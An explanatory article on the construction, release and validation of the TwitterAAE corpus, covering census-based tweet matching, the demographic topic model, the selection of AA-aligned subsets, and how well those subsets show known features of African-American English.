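# How the TwitterAAE corpus of African-American English was built and tested

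## Why the corpus was made and how tweets were matched to neighbourhoods

TwitterAAE is a collection of 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million users in the United States posted in 2013. Each tweet comes with an estimate of how closely its wording resembles the language of mainly African-American neighbourhoods. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the collection to study African-American English (AAE) as people write it online and to test how well existing software processes it. Green is a linguist and the other two are computer scientists, and all three were then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The estimates are based on where people sent the tweets and the words they used, not on anyone reading the tweets and marking them as dialect.

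Natural language processing (NLP) software does tasks such as working out what language a text is in, how its sentences fit together, or whether its writer is pleased or angry. Developers train these programs on large bodies of text. For a long time most of that text was edited prose, much of it from newspapers, in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that schools teach. Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2016), in *Learning a POS tagger for AAVE-like language*, noted that most hand-labelled corpora were newswire, and that very little data existed for tweets, lyrics or subtitles, especially in varieties such as AAE. Dialects had been mainly spoken, so there had been little writing to collect. Twitter made much more dialect writing available, and it also made the lack of training data a more serious problem. Anyone who measured public opinion by running standard software over tweets risked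 misreading dialect speakers, or leaving them out altogether if the program classified their English as a foreign language.

### African-American English and its speakers

AAE, which linguists also call African American Vernacular English (AAVE), has its own grammar, sound patterns and vocabulary. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, gloss the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" *Den* is "then", with the initial *th* sounded as *d*. *Finna*, from "fixing to", is an auxiliary verb that puts the event in the immediate future. (*Af* is general online slang.)

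Some of AAE's grammatical rules are too fine-grained to be the result of careless SAE. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE, part of an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, describes the marker *be*, which signals that something recurs, so "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings. Speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" as a remark about churches in general, but they reject the same sentence about a single pool, because a single pool is always in the same place.

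Blodgett and colleagues write that not all African Americans speak AAE, and not all AAE speakers are African American, though speakers have close ties with particular African-American communities. Other sources support both points. According to APiCS Online, some African Americans grow up with AAE as their native variety, others acquire it as a second one, and some use it only within close networks. *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media* (Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard, 2015) cites work on Latinos in North Carolina who use AAE features as cultural markers.

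Sources differ on how widely African Americans speak AAE. APiCS Online associates it with the working class, while Masis, Eggleston and colleagues write in *Investigating Morphosyntactic Variation in African American English on Twitter* (2023) that most African Americans speak it. They also blame early fieldwork, which concentrated on inner cities, for the myth that AAE is uniform across the country and spoken mainly by working-class men.

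For these reasons, even accurate data on every author's race would identify dialect only imperfectly. Demographics are still useful because the dialect is tied to specific communities, which can be located geographically.

### Earlier ways of finding AAE online

Before 2016, researchers mostly found AAE on Twitter by searching for spellings. Taylor Jones and Christopher Hall mapped more than 30 nonstandard spellings, such as *sholl* for "sure". Their abstract, which Zwicky (2015) reprinted in *Variation in AAVE*, describes dialect regions that follow the Great Migration, the movement of six million African Americans out of the rural South between 1910 and 1970. Jørgensen and colleagues picked 25 word pairs, such as *skreet* and *street* or *brotha* and *brother*, to represent three features of AAE pronunciation. They collected 79,396 tweets with coordinates between May and August 2014 and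 linked each one to census figures for the nearest of 110 large cities.

Blodgett and colleagues objected that keyword searches may not yield a broad sample of how people use AAE. A search for *skreet* would miss a tweet that used habitual *be* but spelled every word as a dictionary does. Keyword searches also return tweets that quote or joke about AAE spellings. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own search, where about one in twenty uses of *bafroom* was of that kind. They had also kept only tweets that the program langid.py classified as English. Blodgett and colleagues later found that langid.py rejects AAE-like tweets more often than others, so the filter probably removed some of the AAE that the search was meant to find.

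The second collection by the same Copenhagen group had a different purpose, which was to train software that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. For it Jørgensen and colleagues gathered 4.5 million sentences from hip-hop lyrics, subtitles of the television series *The Wire* and *The Boondocks*, and tweets from the south-eastern states. Blodgett and colleagues granted that this captured a wide variety of language. They wanted something finer than a region, though, and they wanted the whole country. (Lyrics and television dialogue are also the work of professional writers, which makes them a doubtful guide to everyday conversation.)

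### Why location and not names

The alternative was distant supervision, which means training a model on labels from an indirect outside source when nobody has made labels by hand. Here the source was the US Census, which had to be connected to Twitter accounts.

One possibility was to identify African-American users by their names. Social scientists had used birth records to find names that are common among African Americans, most famously in experiments on hiring. But Twitter profiles hold little information about their owners, and many of the names on them are obviously invented. In *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) tried to match Twitter names to census surname tables and succeeded for 65.9% of their survey participants, even though these people had volunteered their accounts for research.

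Location looked better because many people in 2013 let their phones attach exact coordinates to their tweets, and the Census publishes racial statistics for very small areas.

### From the archive to the census vector

The tweets came from an archive of Twitter's "Gardenhose" stream (later "Decahose"), which Twitter described as a 10% sample of all public tweets. The archive held 16 billion tweets from 2013, of which 90 million, about one in 180, had coordinates inside a US Census block group.

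A block group is one of the smallest areas for which the Census publishes figures, and it typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. A "neighbourhood" in this sense can be a few streets in a city or a very large area of open country. *Population Bias in Geotagged Tweets* (Malik, Lamba and colleagues, 2015) gives a range from 0.002 to about 7,500 square miles.

For each block group, Blodgett and colleagues took four numbers from the 2013 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's rolling survey of households: the shares of residents who are non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic of any race, and Asian. These categories leave out some groups, such as Native Americans, so in a small minority of cases the shares add up to less than one. The team then divided each share by the sum of the four to make them total one. For example, shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 add up to 0.8, so they would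 become 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The team discarded cases where the original sum was below 0.5.

The next step moved from tweets to people. For each user *u* they averaged the four numbers over all of that user's tweets in the data:

$$\pi_u = \frac{1}{|M_u|}\sum_{m \in M_u} d_{b(m)}$$

Here $M_u$ is the set of the user's tweets, $b(m)$ is the block group that tweet $m$ came from, and $d$ holds the four shares for that block group. The result is the user's census vector. A user who sent three tweets from a block group that is 70% Black and one from a block group that is 10% Black gets a Black share of 55%, which applies to all four tweets.

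Blodgett and colleagues describe the vector as a rough proxy for the likely demographics of the author and the author's neighbourhood. They say that reading 55% as the probability that the user is Black needs "strong assumptions", presumably that people tweet from where they live and that the Twitter users in a block group are a random sample of its residents.

They also filtered the tweets, with the general aim of keeping casual conversation. They dropped a tweet if

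- its author had 1,000 or more followers, which presumably removes celebrities, companies and other broadcasters;
- it had three or more hashtags, a habit of promotional accounts;
- it contained "http" (a link), "follow" or "mention", strings they associated with attempts to gain followers;
- it was a retweet, and so somebody else's words, judging by Twitter's own marking or by the string "rt".

These rules can also remove ordinary tweets. The word "follow" is common in conversation, and a literal search for the letters "rt" would delete any tweet containing "party" or "shirt". The filters removed about a third of the 90 million tweets, leaving 59.2 million. The average is 21 tweets per user, but most users have fewer. Malik and colleagues studied geotagged tweets from the same year and found the usual pattern, in which a minority of users sent most of the tweets. Many census vectors must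 therefore be based on only a handful of tweets.

### The first attempt, a seed list

With a vector for every user, the simplest way to find dialect is to ask which words come from which neighbourhoods. Blodgett and colleagues computed, for each word, the average census vector of the people who used it, counting a person once for every use:

$$\pi_w = \frac{\sum_t 1\{w_t = w\}\,\pi_{u(t)}}{\sum_t 1\{w_t = w\}}$$

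The sum runs over every word position $t$ in the corpus, $w_t$ is the word at that position, and $u(t)$ is its author. The words with the highest African-American averages were very nonstandard, which suggested that the census data carried information about dialect.

From this they built a trial corpus. They took the 100 words with the highest averages among those that occurred at least 3,000 times. Then they collected all tweets from users who had at least 10 tweets and used one or more of these words in at least 20% of their tweets. This gave 2.3 million tweets from 41,774 users.

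The method was still a keyword search, with some of the same faults, although the keywords were selected using census data rather than by a linguist. Nothing justified choosing 100 words over 200, or 20% over 10%. People who wrote AAE only occasionally fell below the cut-off. And because the method accepted or rejected whole users, it could not separate a heavy user's AAE tweets from their SAE tweets. The team replaced it with a statistical model that estimates the mix of language in each tweet.

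### Objections to census mapping

That model still starts from the census vectors, so it inherits whatever is wrong with them. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar name this corpus among those that map tweets to census statistics, and give four reasons to distrust the practice. (Their own remedy was to ask users for their race in a survey.)

One reason is that census statistics are out of date. This seems the least serious reason here, since the tweets are from 2013 and the survey figures, though labelled 2013, pool data from 2009 to 2013. One-year figures do not exist for areas as small as block groups. When Malik and colleagues compared five-year estimates like these with the full 2010 census, the correlations were generally around 0.95.

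Twitter users are also not a representative sample of the population. Blodgett and O'Connor acknowledge this and note that African Americans, Hispanics and younger people were markedly over-represented in Twitter's early years. If that is also true within neighbourhoods, a census vector will tend to understate the chance that a given user is Black.

People who attach coordinates to their tweets are also an unusual subset of Twitter users. The best evidence on geotagging comes from Malik and colleagues, who assigned 2.6 million geotagging users from April to July 2013 to block groups and found that they were far from representative of the US population. After controlling for other factors, the number of residents in a block group had no effect on the number of geotagging users. Higher incomes, younger residents, city or coastal locations, and high Asian, Black or Hispanic populations were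 all associated with more geotagging users.

Blodgett and colleagues acknowledged that geotagging users are a particular sample, but argued that it is reasonable to compare users of different races within it. That argument supports a statement such as "this program does worse on one group's tweets than on another's", but not the claim that the corpus represents AAE as a whole. The sample's urban tilt may matter for that broader claim, because Masis and colleagues later found that AAE grammar is especially frequent in the rural South.

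The last and probably most damaging objection is that people tweet away from home. Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues (2016), in *The Geography and Importance of Localness in Geotagged Social Media*, checked posts from Twitter, Flickr and the check-in service Swarm and found that only about 75% were local to the poster's home area, measured by county. Block groups are far smaller, so a tweet from work, school or a friend's house can be local to the county and still be matched to the wrong neighbourhood's figures. Averaging over a user's tweets reduces the effect of a stray one, but it will not remove the effect of a workplace where someone spends forty hours a week. Calling the vector a "rough proxy" acknowledges this problem but does not measure the error.

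### The later collection

The same laboratory has since built a larger collection from the same archive. In the notes to their filtering code, Masis, Eggleston and colleagues (2023) describe about 227 million geotagged tweets by 7.4 million authors, from May 2011 to April 2015. They loosened the follower limit to under 5,000 and kept the rule on hashtags. Their main addition was to filter tweets by the software that posted them. They reviewed the 125 most frequent posting programs by hand and kept about two dozen that ordinary people used, such as Twitter's own phone apps. They excluded job-advertising services and automatic cross-posts from Instagram and Foursquare.

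The new collection contains 92.8% of the tweets in the 2016 corpus (56 million according to the notes, not 59.2 million). The software check is the most likely reason for most of the missing 7.2%, since the follower limit had become looser and the hashtag rule had not changed. If so, roughly one tweet in fourteen in TwitterAAE came from programs that the corpus's makers would no longer accept.

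## The language model, the subsets drawn from it and their release

The statistical model that replaced the seed list makes a separate estimate for each tweet, based partly on the author's census vector and partly on the tweet's words.

The language model is a mixed-membership model, so one tweet can belong to several categories in different proportions. The categories are the four census groups. Each has a topic, which here means a probability for every word in the vocabulary rather than a subject of conversation. These probabilities describe how often each word appears in one kind of language. Blodgett and colleagues fixed the number of topics at four and used the census vectors to tie each one to a group. With ordinary topic models, the topics are not defined in advance, and researchers have to guess what each one stands for.

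### The model step by step

The model rests on a deliberately simple story about how people produce tweets:

1. The tweet gets a mixture, which is four shares that add up to one. The shares are random, but on average they equal the author's census vector.
2. Each word position gets one of the four topics at random, with the mixture's shares as the odds.
3. The word itself comes at random from that topic's list.

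In symbols:

$$\phi_k \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\beta/V), \qquad \theta_m \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha\,\pi_u), \qquad z_t \sim \theta_m, \qquad w_t \sim \phi_{z_t}$$

The sign $\sim$ means "is drawn at random from". Topic $k$ has the word list $\phi_k$, and the vocabulary has $V$ words. Tweet $m$ has the mixture $\theta_m$, and its author $u$ has the census vector $\pi_u$. The word at position $t$ is $w_t$, and its topic is $z_t$. "Dir" is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one.

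The setting $\beta$ keeps a word's probability in a topic from being zero just because the word has not yet appeared there. The other setting, $\alpha$, controls how closely the mixtures follow the census vector. If $\alpha$ were enormous, all of a user's tweets would have the census vector as their mixture, whatever words they contained. A smaller $\alpha$ lets the mixture vary between tweets, so the model allows for a person who writes AAE in one tweet and SAE in the next.

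The model does not use word order, so it treats "Sue be singing" and "singing be Sue" as identical. All three words are also common in SAE. The model therefore cannot recognise habitual *be* as a construction. If such a tweet gets a high AA proportion, the reason is its individual words or the place it came from.

### Fitting the model

In the real data only the words and the census vectors are visible, and the topics and mixtures have to be worked out from them. Blodgett and colleagues did this with collapsed Gibbs sampling. Every word in the corpus starts with some topic. The program then goes through the corpus one word at a time, sets that word's topic aside, and draws a new one. The odds depend on the topics that all the other words have at that moment:

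$$\Pr(z_t = k) \;\propto\; \frac{\beta/V + N_{wk}}{\beta + N_k}\;\times\;\frac{\alpha\,\pi_{uk} + N_{mk}}{\alpha + N_m}$$

Across the corpus, $N_{wk}$ is the number of times word $w$ has topic $k$, and $N_k$ is the total number of words with topic $k$. In this tweet, $N_{mk}$ is the number of words with topic $k$, and $N_m$ is the total number of words. All four counts exclude the word being reconsidered. $\pi_{uk}$ is the share of group $k$ in the author's census vector. The sign $\propto$ means that the program calculates the right-hand side for each of the four topics and then scales the results to add up to one.

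The first fraction measures how typical the word is of the topic. The second measures how much of the topic is already in the tweet, counting the census vector as $\alpha$ extra words.

The model has no list of AAE words. Its only outside information is the census vectors, so the African-American topic at first collects words that are common among users whose vectors show high Black shares. Those words then affect how the model sorts other tweets. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can move away from the African-American topic if its wording is more typical of another topic. As this repeats, the topics' word lists become more distinctive.

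The vocabulary consisted of the 191,873 words that at least 20 different users had used. The team replaced all rarer words with a single placeholder, so a very unusual spelling gave the model almost no information, however distinctive it was. The corpus contained 586 million tokens (roughly, words), about ten per tweet. Each pass through the corpus took 80 seconds on a single processor core. The fit stopped improving after 100 to 200 passes. The team ran 300 and averaged the counts from the last 50. The AA proportion of a tweet or user is the share of words assigned to the African-American topic in those averaged counts.

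The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10. They call this choice "inherently difficult" because race is only loosely linked to AAE for individual authors, and census figures only roughly indicate race. With $\alpha = 10$, users' AA proportions had a correlation of about 0.8 with the Black shares in their census vectors. This correlation doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because the census vector is one of the model's inputs and a higher $\alpha$ would have raised it.

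### Why there are four topics

In early experiments the team used only two categories, African-American and everything else, and Spanish words ended up in the African-American topic. A model with two categories has to put Spanish in one of them. (It may have chosen this one because Hispanic users tended to live nearer to Black neighbourhoods than white users did, though the team does not give a reason.)

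Using four categories moved the Spanish words from the African-American topic to the Asian topic, rather than the Hispanic one. The Asian topic also took in other foreign languages. Its share of users' language had a correlation of only 0.29 with the Asian share in their census vectors, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three topics. Blodgett and colleagues concluded that the Asian topic works at least partly as a background topic, which collects material that fits nowhere else. They were also unsure what the Hispanic topic represented, and they used only the African-American and white topics from then on.

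### Two ways to get a high AA proportion

An invented example shows how a single word can override the neighbourhood. Suppose that a user's census vector is 5% Black, and that the model has given four of the five words in a tweet to the white topic. The fifth word is 100 times likelier under the African-American topic than under any other. The denominator of the second fraction is the same for every topic and drops out, which leaves

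- African-American topic: 100 × (0 + 10 × 0.05) = 50
- the other three topics together: 1 × (4 + 10 × 0.95) = 13.5

The model assigns the fifth word to the African-American topic with probability 50 / 63.5, or about 0.79, even though almost nobody in the user's neighbourhood is Black. The tweet as a whole is still far from AA-aligned, because one word in five at 0.79 gives an AA proportion of roughly 16%.

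A tweet with no dialect in it can also pass the 80% threshold because of its author's census data. If a user's census vector is 90% Black and 10% white, and the ten words of a tweet are all equally likely under every topic, the words carry no information about the topic. Each word is then assigned to the African-American topic with an average probability of 0.9, so the tweet's AA proportion is about 90%.

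This can happen because $\alpha = 10$ makes the census vector count for as much as ten words, and the average tweet has about ten. The text can still offset the census vector if its words consistently favor another topic. If each of those ten words were twice as likely under the white topic as under the African-American one, the AA proportion would fall to about two-thirds. The main worry is therefore tweets that are very short or whose words don't strongly favor any topic, because they do little to offset the census vector. Blodgett and O'Connor report that 41.7% of AA-aligned messages have five tokens or fewer.

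Blodgett and O'Connor acknowledge that a high AA proportion can come from either the census vector or words largely exclusive to the African-American topic. Readers cannot tell which from the proportion alone.

### Selecting the subsets

The team needed sets of actual tweets to test software and look for grammatical constructions. For the AA-aligned set, they took every tweet by users whose AA proportion was at least 80% and whose Hispanic and Asian proportions totaled less than 5%. They built the white-aligned set the same way, using the white proportion. This gave 830,000 AA-aligned and 7.3 million white-aligned tweets, about 1.4% and 12% of the corpus's 59.2 million tweets.

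The 5% limit was meant to keep out foreign languages, but it probably also favoured users from places where nearly everyone is Black or white. Neutral words leave the census shares unchanged, so a user from a neighbourhood that is 10% Hispanic would tend to fail the limit unless their wording lowered the Hispanic proportion. Combining all of a user's tweets does not reduce the influence of location, because the model uses the same census vector for each one.

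These subsets were selected by user, so some of the tweets in them have low AA proportions. If a user wrote nine tweets at 90% and one of the same length at 30%, the user's overall figure would be 84% and all ten would be included. Blodgett and O'Connor later selected individual tweets with an AA proportion above 0.8. *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English* (Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor, 2018) used much the same method to pick 250 tweets from each side for grammatical annotation. A message-based subset leaves out the 30% tweet and can include strongly AA-aligned tweets by people who usually write differently. Short tweets are more of a problem with this method, because a three-word tweet can pass the threshold on very little evidence.

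### What the team released

In 2016 Blodgett and colleagues offered the message IDs of the two user-based subsets, in line with Twitter's terms of service. Anyone with an ID could request the tweet from Twitter if it still existed. In 2017 Blodgett and O'Connor described a public corpus of all 59.2 million tweets, with the model's proportions for each one.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used this larger release in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. According to *Preparing the datasets*, the instructions that go with their code, the user downloads TwitterAAE-full-v1.zip from the University of Massachusetts site and runs a script on a file named twitteraae_all. The user needs Twitter access keys to get a second dataset, some of whose tweets may have disappeared. The instructions do not require keys for TwitterAAE, which suggests that the archive contains the text of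 the tweets as well as their IDs.

Researchers were still using the corpus in 2026. A much smaller copy is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. *Convert dataset to Parquet*, a change to that copy proposed by SaylorTwift, would replace the separate African-American and white files with one file of 100,000 tweets. The new file would have a single column, for the text. Without the proportions or a subset label, it would be of little use for comparing dialects.

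### Why papers give different sizes

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark, uses all the tweets in both user-based subsets and also gives their sizes as 830,000 and 7.3 million. Other papers give larger numbers, and only some of the differences have a documented cause.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, had 1.1 million AA-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. Their stated rule is looser than the original. They kept the 80% threshold but allowed the combined Hispanic and Asian proportions to reach 10%. They also averaged the proportions over a user's tweets, whereas the 2016 paper counted words. It is fairly safe to infer that the looser limit accounts for most of the increase. The white-aligned set doubled while the AA-aligned set grew by only a third, as one would expect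 if more of the white-aligned users lived in areas with a modest Hispanic or Asian population.

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, describe TwitterAAE itself as 1.1 million tweets from users who were likely to use terms associated with the dialect. They sampled 110,000 of these tweets to save money. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) samples 20,000 tweets from a corpus of 1.15 million. Both corpus sizes are close to Davidson and colleagues' 1.1 million, so all three probably come from the same looser selection, or from a ready-made file that contains it.

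The reported size of the whole corpus also varies. Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor trained word representations on it and put it at 60.8 million tweets, 1.6 million more than the original figure, without explaining the difference. Duplicates could explain some of the 2.7% gap, but probably not all of it. In *Tw4Yr Filters* (2023), the notes on the laboratory's later collection, Masis and colleagues give counts with and without duplicates that differ by only about 0.3%. They also give a lower figure of 56 million for the 2016 corpus, without explaining it. These differences matter little for results from samples of a few thousand tweets, but a paper that says only "the TwitterAAE corpus" may be referring to any of these sets.

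### The public model and the meaning of a score

The laboratory also released the trained model so that anyone can score new text. slanglab's *twitteraae*, a GitHub repository, contains the vocabulary, the averaged counts and a short program that returns four proportions for any list of words. The program is written for Python 2.7, which has been unsupported since 2020, but the counts are in plain text files that other software could use.

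A new piece of text has no census vector, so the program starts from equal weights for the four topics. The weights are also very small. Blodgett and colleagues set each to 1/16, so together they count for a quarter of a word instead of ten words. The program then estimates, for each word, the probability that it came from each topic:

$$q_t(k) \;\propto\; \left(N_{-t,k} + \tfrac{1}{16}\right)\phi_{k,w_t}$$

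$q_t(k)$ is the probability of topic $k$ for word $t$, $\phi_{k,w_t}$ is the probability of that word in the topic's list, and $N_{-t,k}$ is the sum of the current probabilities of topic $k$ over the other words. The program repeats this calculation for all the words until the values settle, then averages them over the words. In the team's tests, the values settled within five rounds.

A score from this program is therefore a different quantity from a proportion in the released corpus, even though both come from the same trained model. The ten neutral words from the 90% Black neighbourhood have an AA proportion of about 0.9 in the corpus, but the program would give AA 0.25, the same score as each of the other three topics. Users of the corpus can check a tweet by comparing the two values. If the proportion is high and the score is low, the tweet's AA-aligned status depends mostly on the census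 vector.

In the README file, slanglab warns that the scores are not probabilities about the author's demographics. They are estimates of the proportion of words that come from a demographically associated language or dialect, and only the African-American and white scores are reliable. "Hello there", for example, scores 0.17 for the African-American topic and 0.33 for the white one. The text "af af af" has an African-American score of 0.84, which does not mean that its writer was 84% likely to be Black. *Af* is internet slang and not one of the features that linguists use to define AAE, but it scores high because in 2013 it was more typical of tweets that the model linked to Black neighbourhoods.

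Several users of the corpus have nevertheless read the numbers that way. Elazar and Goldberg describe the 80% threshold as confidence in "the probability of the authors' race", and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* describes it as the probability that the poster belongs to the group. The 2016 paper may have encouraged this reading by using the term "posterior probability" throughout. There, the term refers to the probability that a word picked at random from a user's tweets has a given topic. Davidson and colleagues were more careful and noted that members of the group may not have written all the tweets in their sets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a survey of more than 200 datasets by Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), uses the term "documentation sparsity" for the general problem of information that exists but does not reach the people who need it.

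The misreading can affect results. Elazar and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict the race label from the text of a tweet, and it was right 83.9% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. The labels came partly from the words in the tweets, so a program that sees the same words should recover many of them. This makes the result less striking as evidence of how much people's writing gives away their race. Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge this and call the data an extreme case.

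Their paper calls the corpus DIAL. That name is still used in debiasing research, which tries to remove information about race or gender from the internal workings of language software. Two recent examples, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), test on a version that labels each tweet "happy" or "sad".

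Elazar and Goldberg, not Blodgett and colleagues, made those sentiment labels. They automatically labeled tweets as positive or negative based on emojis and emoticons such as :) or :(, then deleted these symbols from the text. They discarded tweets with both positive and negative symbols. Many of the tweets their classifier got wrong were ambiguous without the symbol, such as "I can't take Amanda seriously", which had a positive label.

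## Whether the selected tweets show known features of the dialect

A high AA proportion means that a tweet fits the model's African-American topic, but not that the topic has anything to do with AAE. Blodgett and colleagues thought it impractical to check this by reading the 830,000 AA-aligned tweets, so they relied on what linguists had already documented. If the topic had captured the dialect, well-known AAE spellings should have a high probability in it, and well-known AAE constructions should be more common in the tweets with high AA proportions. Nobody had given the model a list of such features, so it could have failed. (Reading a few hundred tweets would have been practical, and two of the three researchers later did so with a colleague.)

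### Words missing from the dictionary

For the checks on single words, the team needed a measure of how strongly a word leans towards the African-American topic. They used the ratio

$$r_{AA}(w) = \frac{p(w \mid z = \mathrm{AA})}{p(w \mid z \neq \mathrm{AA})}$$

The numerator is the probability of word $w$ in the African-American topic, and the denominator is its probability in the other three topics combined. If a word accounts for 6 in every 10,000 words of the African-American topic and 2 in every 10,000 of the rest, its ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the word is equally probable in both. The team called a word heavily AA-aligned if its ratio was at least 2, and defined heavily white-aligned words the same way.

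They then checked both groups of words against a list of 627,685 English words, which lacked 79.1% of the heavily AA-aligned words and 58.2% of the heavily white-aligned ones. Both figures are high because each distinct word counts once, however rare, and Twitter has many rare slang words, names and typing errors. The percentages are much lower in running text, though the gap remains. When Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor checked 500 tweets against a smaller dictionary in 2018, it lacked 18.0% of the words in the AA-aligned tweets and 10.7% of those in the white-aligned ones.

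This is the weakest of the checks, since a word can be missing from a dictionary without being AAE. Many of the words with high ratios were abbreviated spellings such as *dwn* ("down") and *dnt* ("don't"), which don't correspond to any feature in the linguistic literature. A younger or more informal group of users would produce more of these whatever dialect they spoke. Browsing the list did turn up at least one thing that linguists might want to follow up. The spelling *thoe* ("though") often appeared as a comment on what came before, as in "Girl Madison outfit THOE", roughly "Girl, how about Madison's outfit!" (The same tweet leaves out the possessive *'s*, which is an established AAE feature.)

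### Spellings based on sound

The next check used spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation. The team took 31 of them from two earlier Twitter studies, one by Jørgensen and colleagues and one by Taylor Jones. Some drop an *r* (*brotha* for "brother"), some drop a *d* or *g* at the start of a word (*iont* for "I don't"), and some write *th* as *d* (*dey* for "they").

Of the 31 spellings, 30 had a ratio of at least 1, and 13 had a ratio of at least 100. The highest were *sholl* ("sure") at 1,802, *iont* at 931, *wea* ("where") at 870, *talmbout* ("talking about") at 810 and *sumn* ("something") at 521. The only spelling below 1 was *brotha*, which the team thought had come into general use as a separate word.

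A ratio above 1 is easy to reach, so the 13 spellings with ratios above 100 are more impressive. But the model's repeated sorting makes the topics' word lists more distinct, so a moderate difference between neighbourhoods can become an enormous ratio. The ratio of 1,802 for *sholl* therefore does not mean that people in Black neighbourhoods wrote it 1,802 times as often as everyone else.

Jørgensen and colleagues warned that spelling may not be good evidence of speech, because people do not spell the way they pronounce, although they cited evidence of some causal link between the two. They noted that *d* for *th* also occurs in nonstandard northern varieties of English, so *dey* on its own is not proof of AAE.

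### Searching for grammar

The grammar check looked at three markers that come before a verb:

| Marker | Example | In standard English | Frequency in AA-aligned tweets relative to white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | I be tripping bruh | I'm always overreacting, man | 11.94 times |
| Future *gone* | Then she gon be single Af | Then she's going to be very single | 14.26 times |
| Completive *done* | I done laughed so hard that I'm weak | I have laughed so hard that I'm weak | 8.68 times |

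Completive *done* stresses that an action is finished.

Blodgett and colleagues ran a program that labels each word's part of speech, choosing one that Jørgensen and colleagues had found about equally accurate on AAE and other tweets. To find habitual *be*, they then searched for a pronoun followed by *be* or *b* followed by a verb. Searching for the word *be* alone would have been useless, because most uses of it are ordinary English. In *Disambiguation of morpho-syntactic features of African American English*, Santiago, Martin and colleagues (2022) found that only 477 (9%) of 5,133 hand-labelled examples from interviews with AAE speakers were habitual. For the other two markers, Blodgett and colleagues searched for *gone*, *gne* or *gon* before a verb, and for *done* or *dne* before a verb.

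These patterns miss some real uses of the features and match some standard English. "Should he be eating?" is standard English, but it has a pronoun, *be* and a verb in a row. The search patterns in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) exclude such cases by checking for an earlier auxiliary like *should*. "I'm done trying" is also standard English but fits the pattern for *done*, which may be one reason *done* has the lowest ratio of the three. Such false matches are likely to be common in both sets of tweets. They would pull the ratios towards 1, so the true differences could well be larger than reported.

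The patterns also miss a lot. They miss "I be in my office by 7:30", an example from Santiago and colleagues meaning "I'm usually in my office by 7:30", because it has no verb after *be*. They miss "Fees be looking upside my head", from the 2018 sample, because it has a noun before *be*. These misses matter less for a comparison, provided that they are about as common in both groups.

The team also tested whether the constructions became more common as the AA proportion rose. They divided the scale into tenths, drew 200,000 tweets from each, and counted the share that contained each construction. All three shares rose with the AA proportion up to the band from 0.7 to 0.8, then fell.

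Blodgett and colleagues suggest that the fall might be due to tweet length. Tweets averaged 9.4 words in the whole sample but 8.6 and 7.1 in the top two bands, and a shorter tweet has less room for any construction. Length probably isn't the only reason, since some short tweets reach the top of the scale because of their author's location and not their wording. The usual cut-off of 0.8 for selecting individual tweets is just above the band where these constructions are most common.

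In an earlier study, *Now We Stronger Than Ever*, Stewart (2014) searched about 200 million geotagged tweets from the second half of 2013 for similar sequences. Users with at least one match for habitual *be* tweeted from ZIP-code areas that were 14.4% Black on average, compared with 13.7% for all users. Blodgett and colleagues cite this study as support for the link between AAE features and Black neighbourhoods, but Stewart called the results for individual constructions statistically inconclusive.

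The two findings are compatible. Stewart counted each user once, so one false match counted as much as regular use, and the patterns were loose enough to match a dropped form of *be* in the tweets of 45.6% of users. Blodgett and colleagues compared only the two ends of the scale and had selected their tweets partly by wording, so much of the contrast they found may come from the model's use of words rather than from the census figures.

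### The hand count of 2018

In the 250 AA-aligned and 250 white-aligned tweets that they annotated, both message-based samples, Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor also counted seven grammatical features of AAE:

| Feature | Example | In standard English | AA-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped copula | MY bestfrienddd mad at me tho | My best friend is mad at me, though | 44 | 0 |
| Habitual *be* | u don't be around tho | You aren't usually around, though | 10 | 0 |
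| Dropped possessive *'s* | dat man gf | that man's girlfriend | 5 | 0 |
| Dropped *-s* on a verb | When a female owe you | When a woman owes you | 5 | 0 |
| Future *gone* | she gone dance | She's going to dance | 4 | 0 |
| *It is* for *there is* | It was too much goin on | There was too much going on | 2 | 1 |
| Completive *done* | I done let alot of time pass by | I have let a lot of time pass by | 1 | 0 |
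| **Total** | | | **71** | **1** |

The copula is the verb *be* when it links a subject to a description. AAE speakers can leave it out only under certain conditions. For example, it has to be in the present tense and can't be negative, stressed or in the first person. Speakers can say "he woke" for "he is woke" (politically aware), but would not drop the *am* from "I am woke".

Reading the tweets gives better evidence than the pattern search, because people could recognise a dropped copula or a habitual *be* after a noun. The sample is small, though, so finding no dropped copulas in 250 white-aligned tweets is compatible with a true rate of about one in 80.

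The researchers also counted 80 instances of spellings such as *dat* ("that"), *ova* ("over") and *iont* in the AA-aligned tweets, and none in the white-aligned ones. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because their paper introduces the list as spellings that appear in the AA-aligned tweets and never in the others. If they chose the spellings that way, the count for the white-aligned tweets had to be zero.

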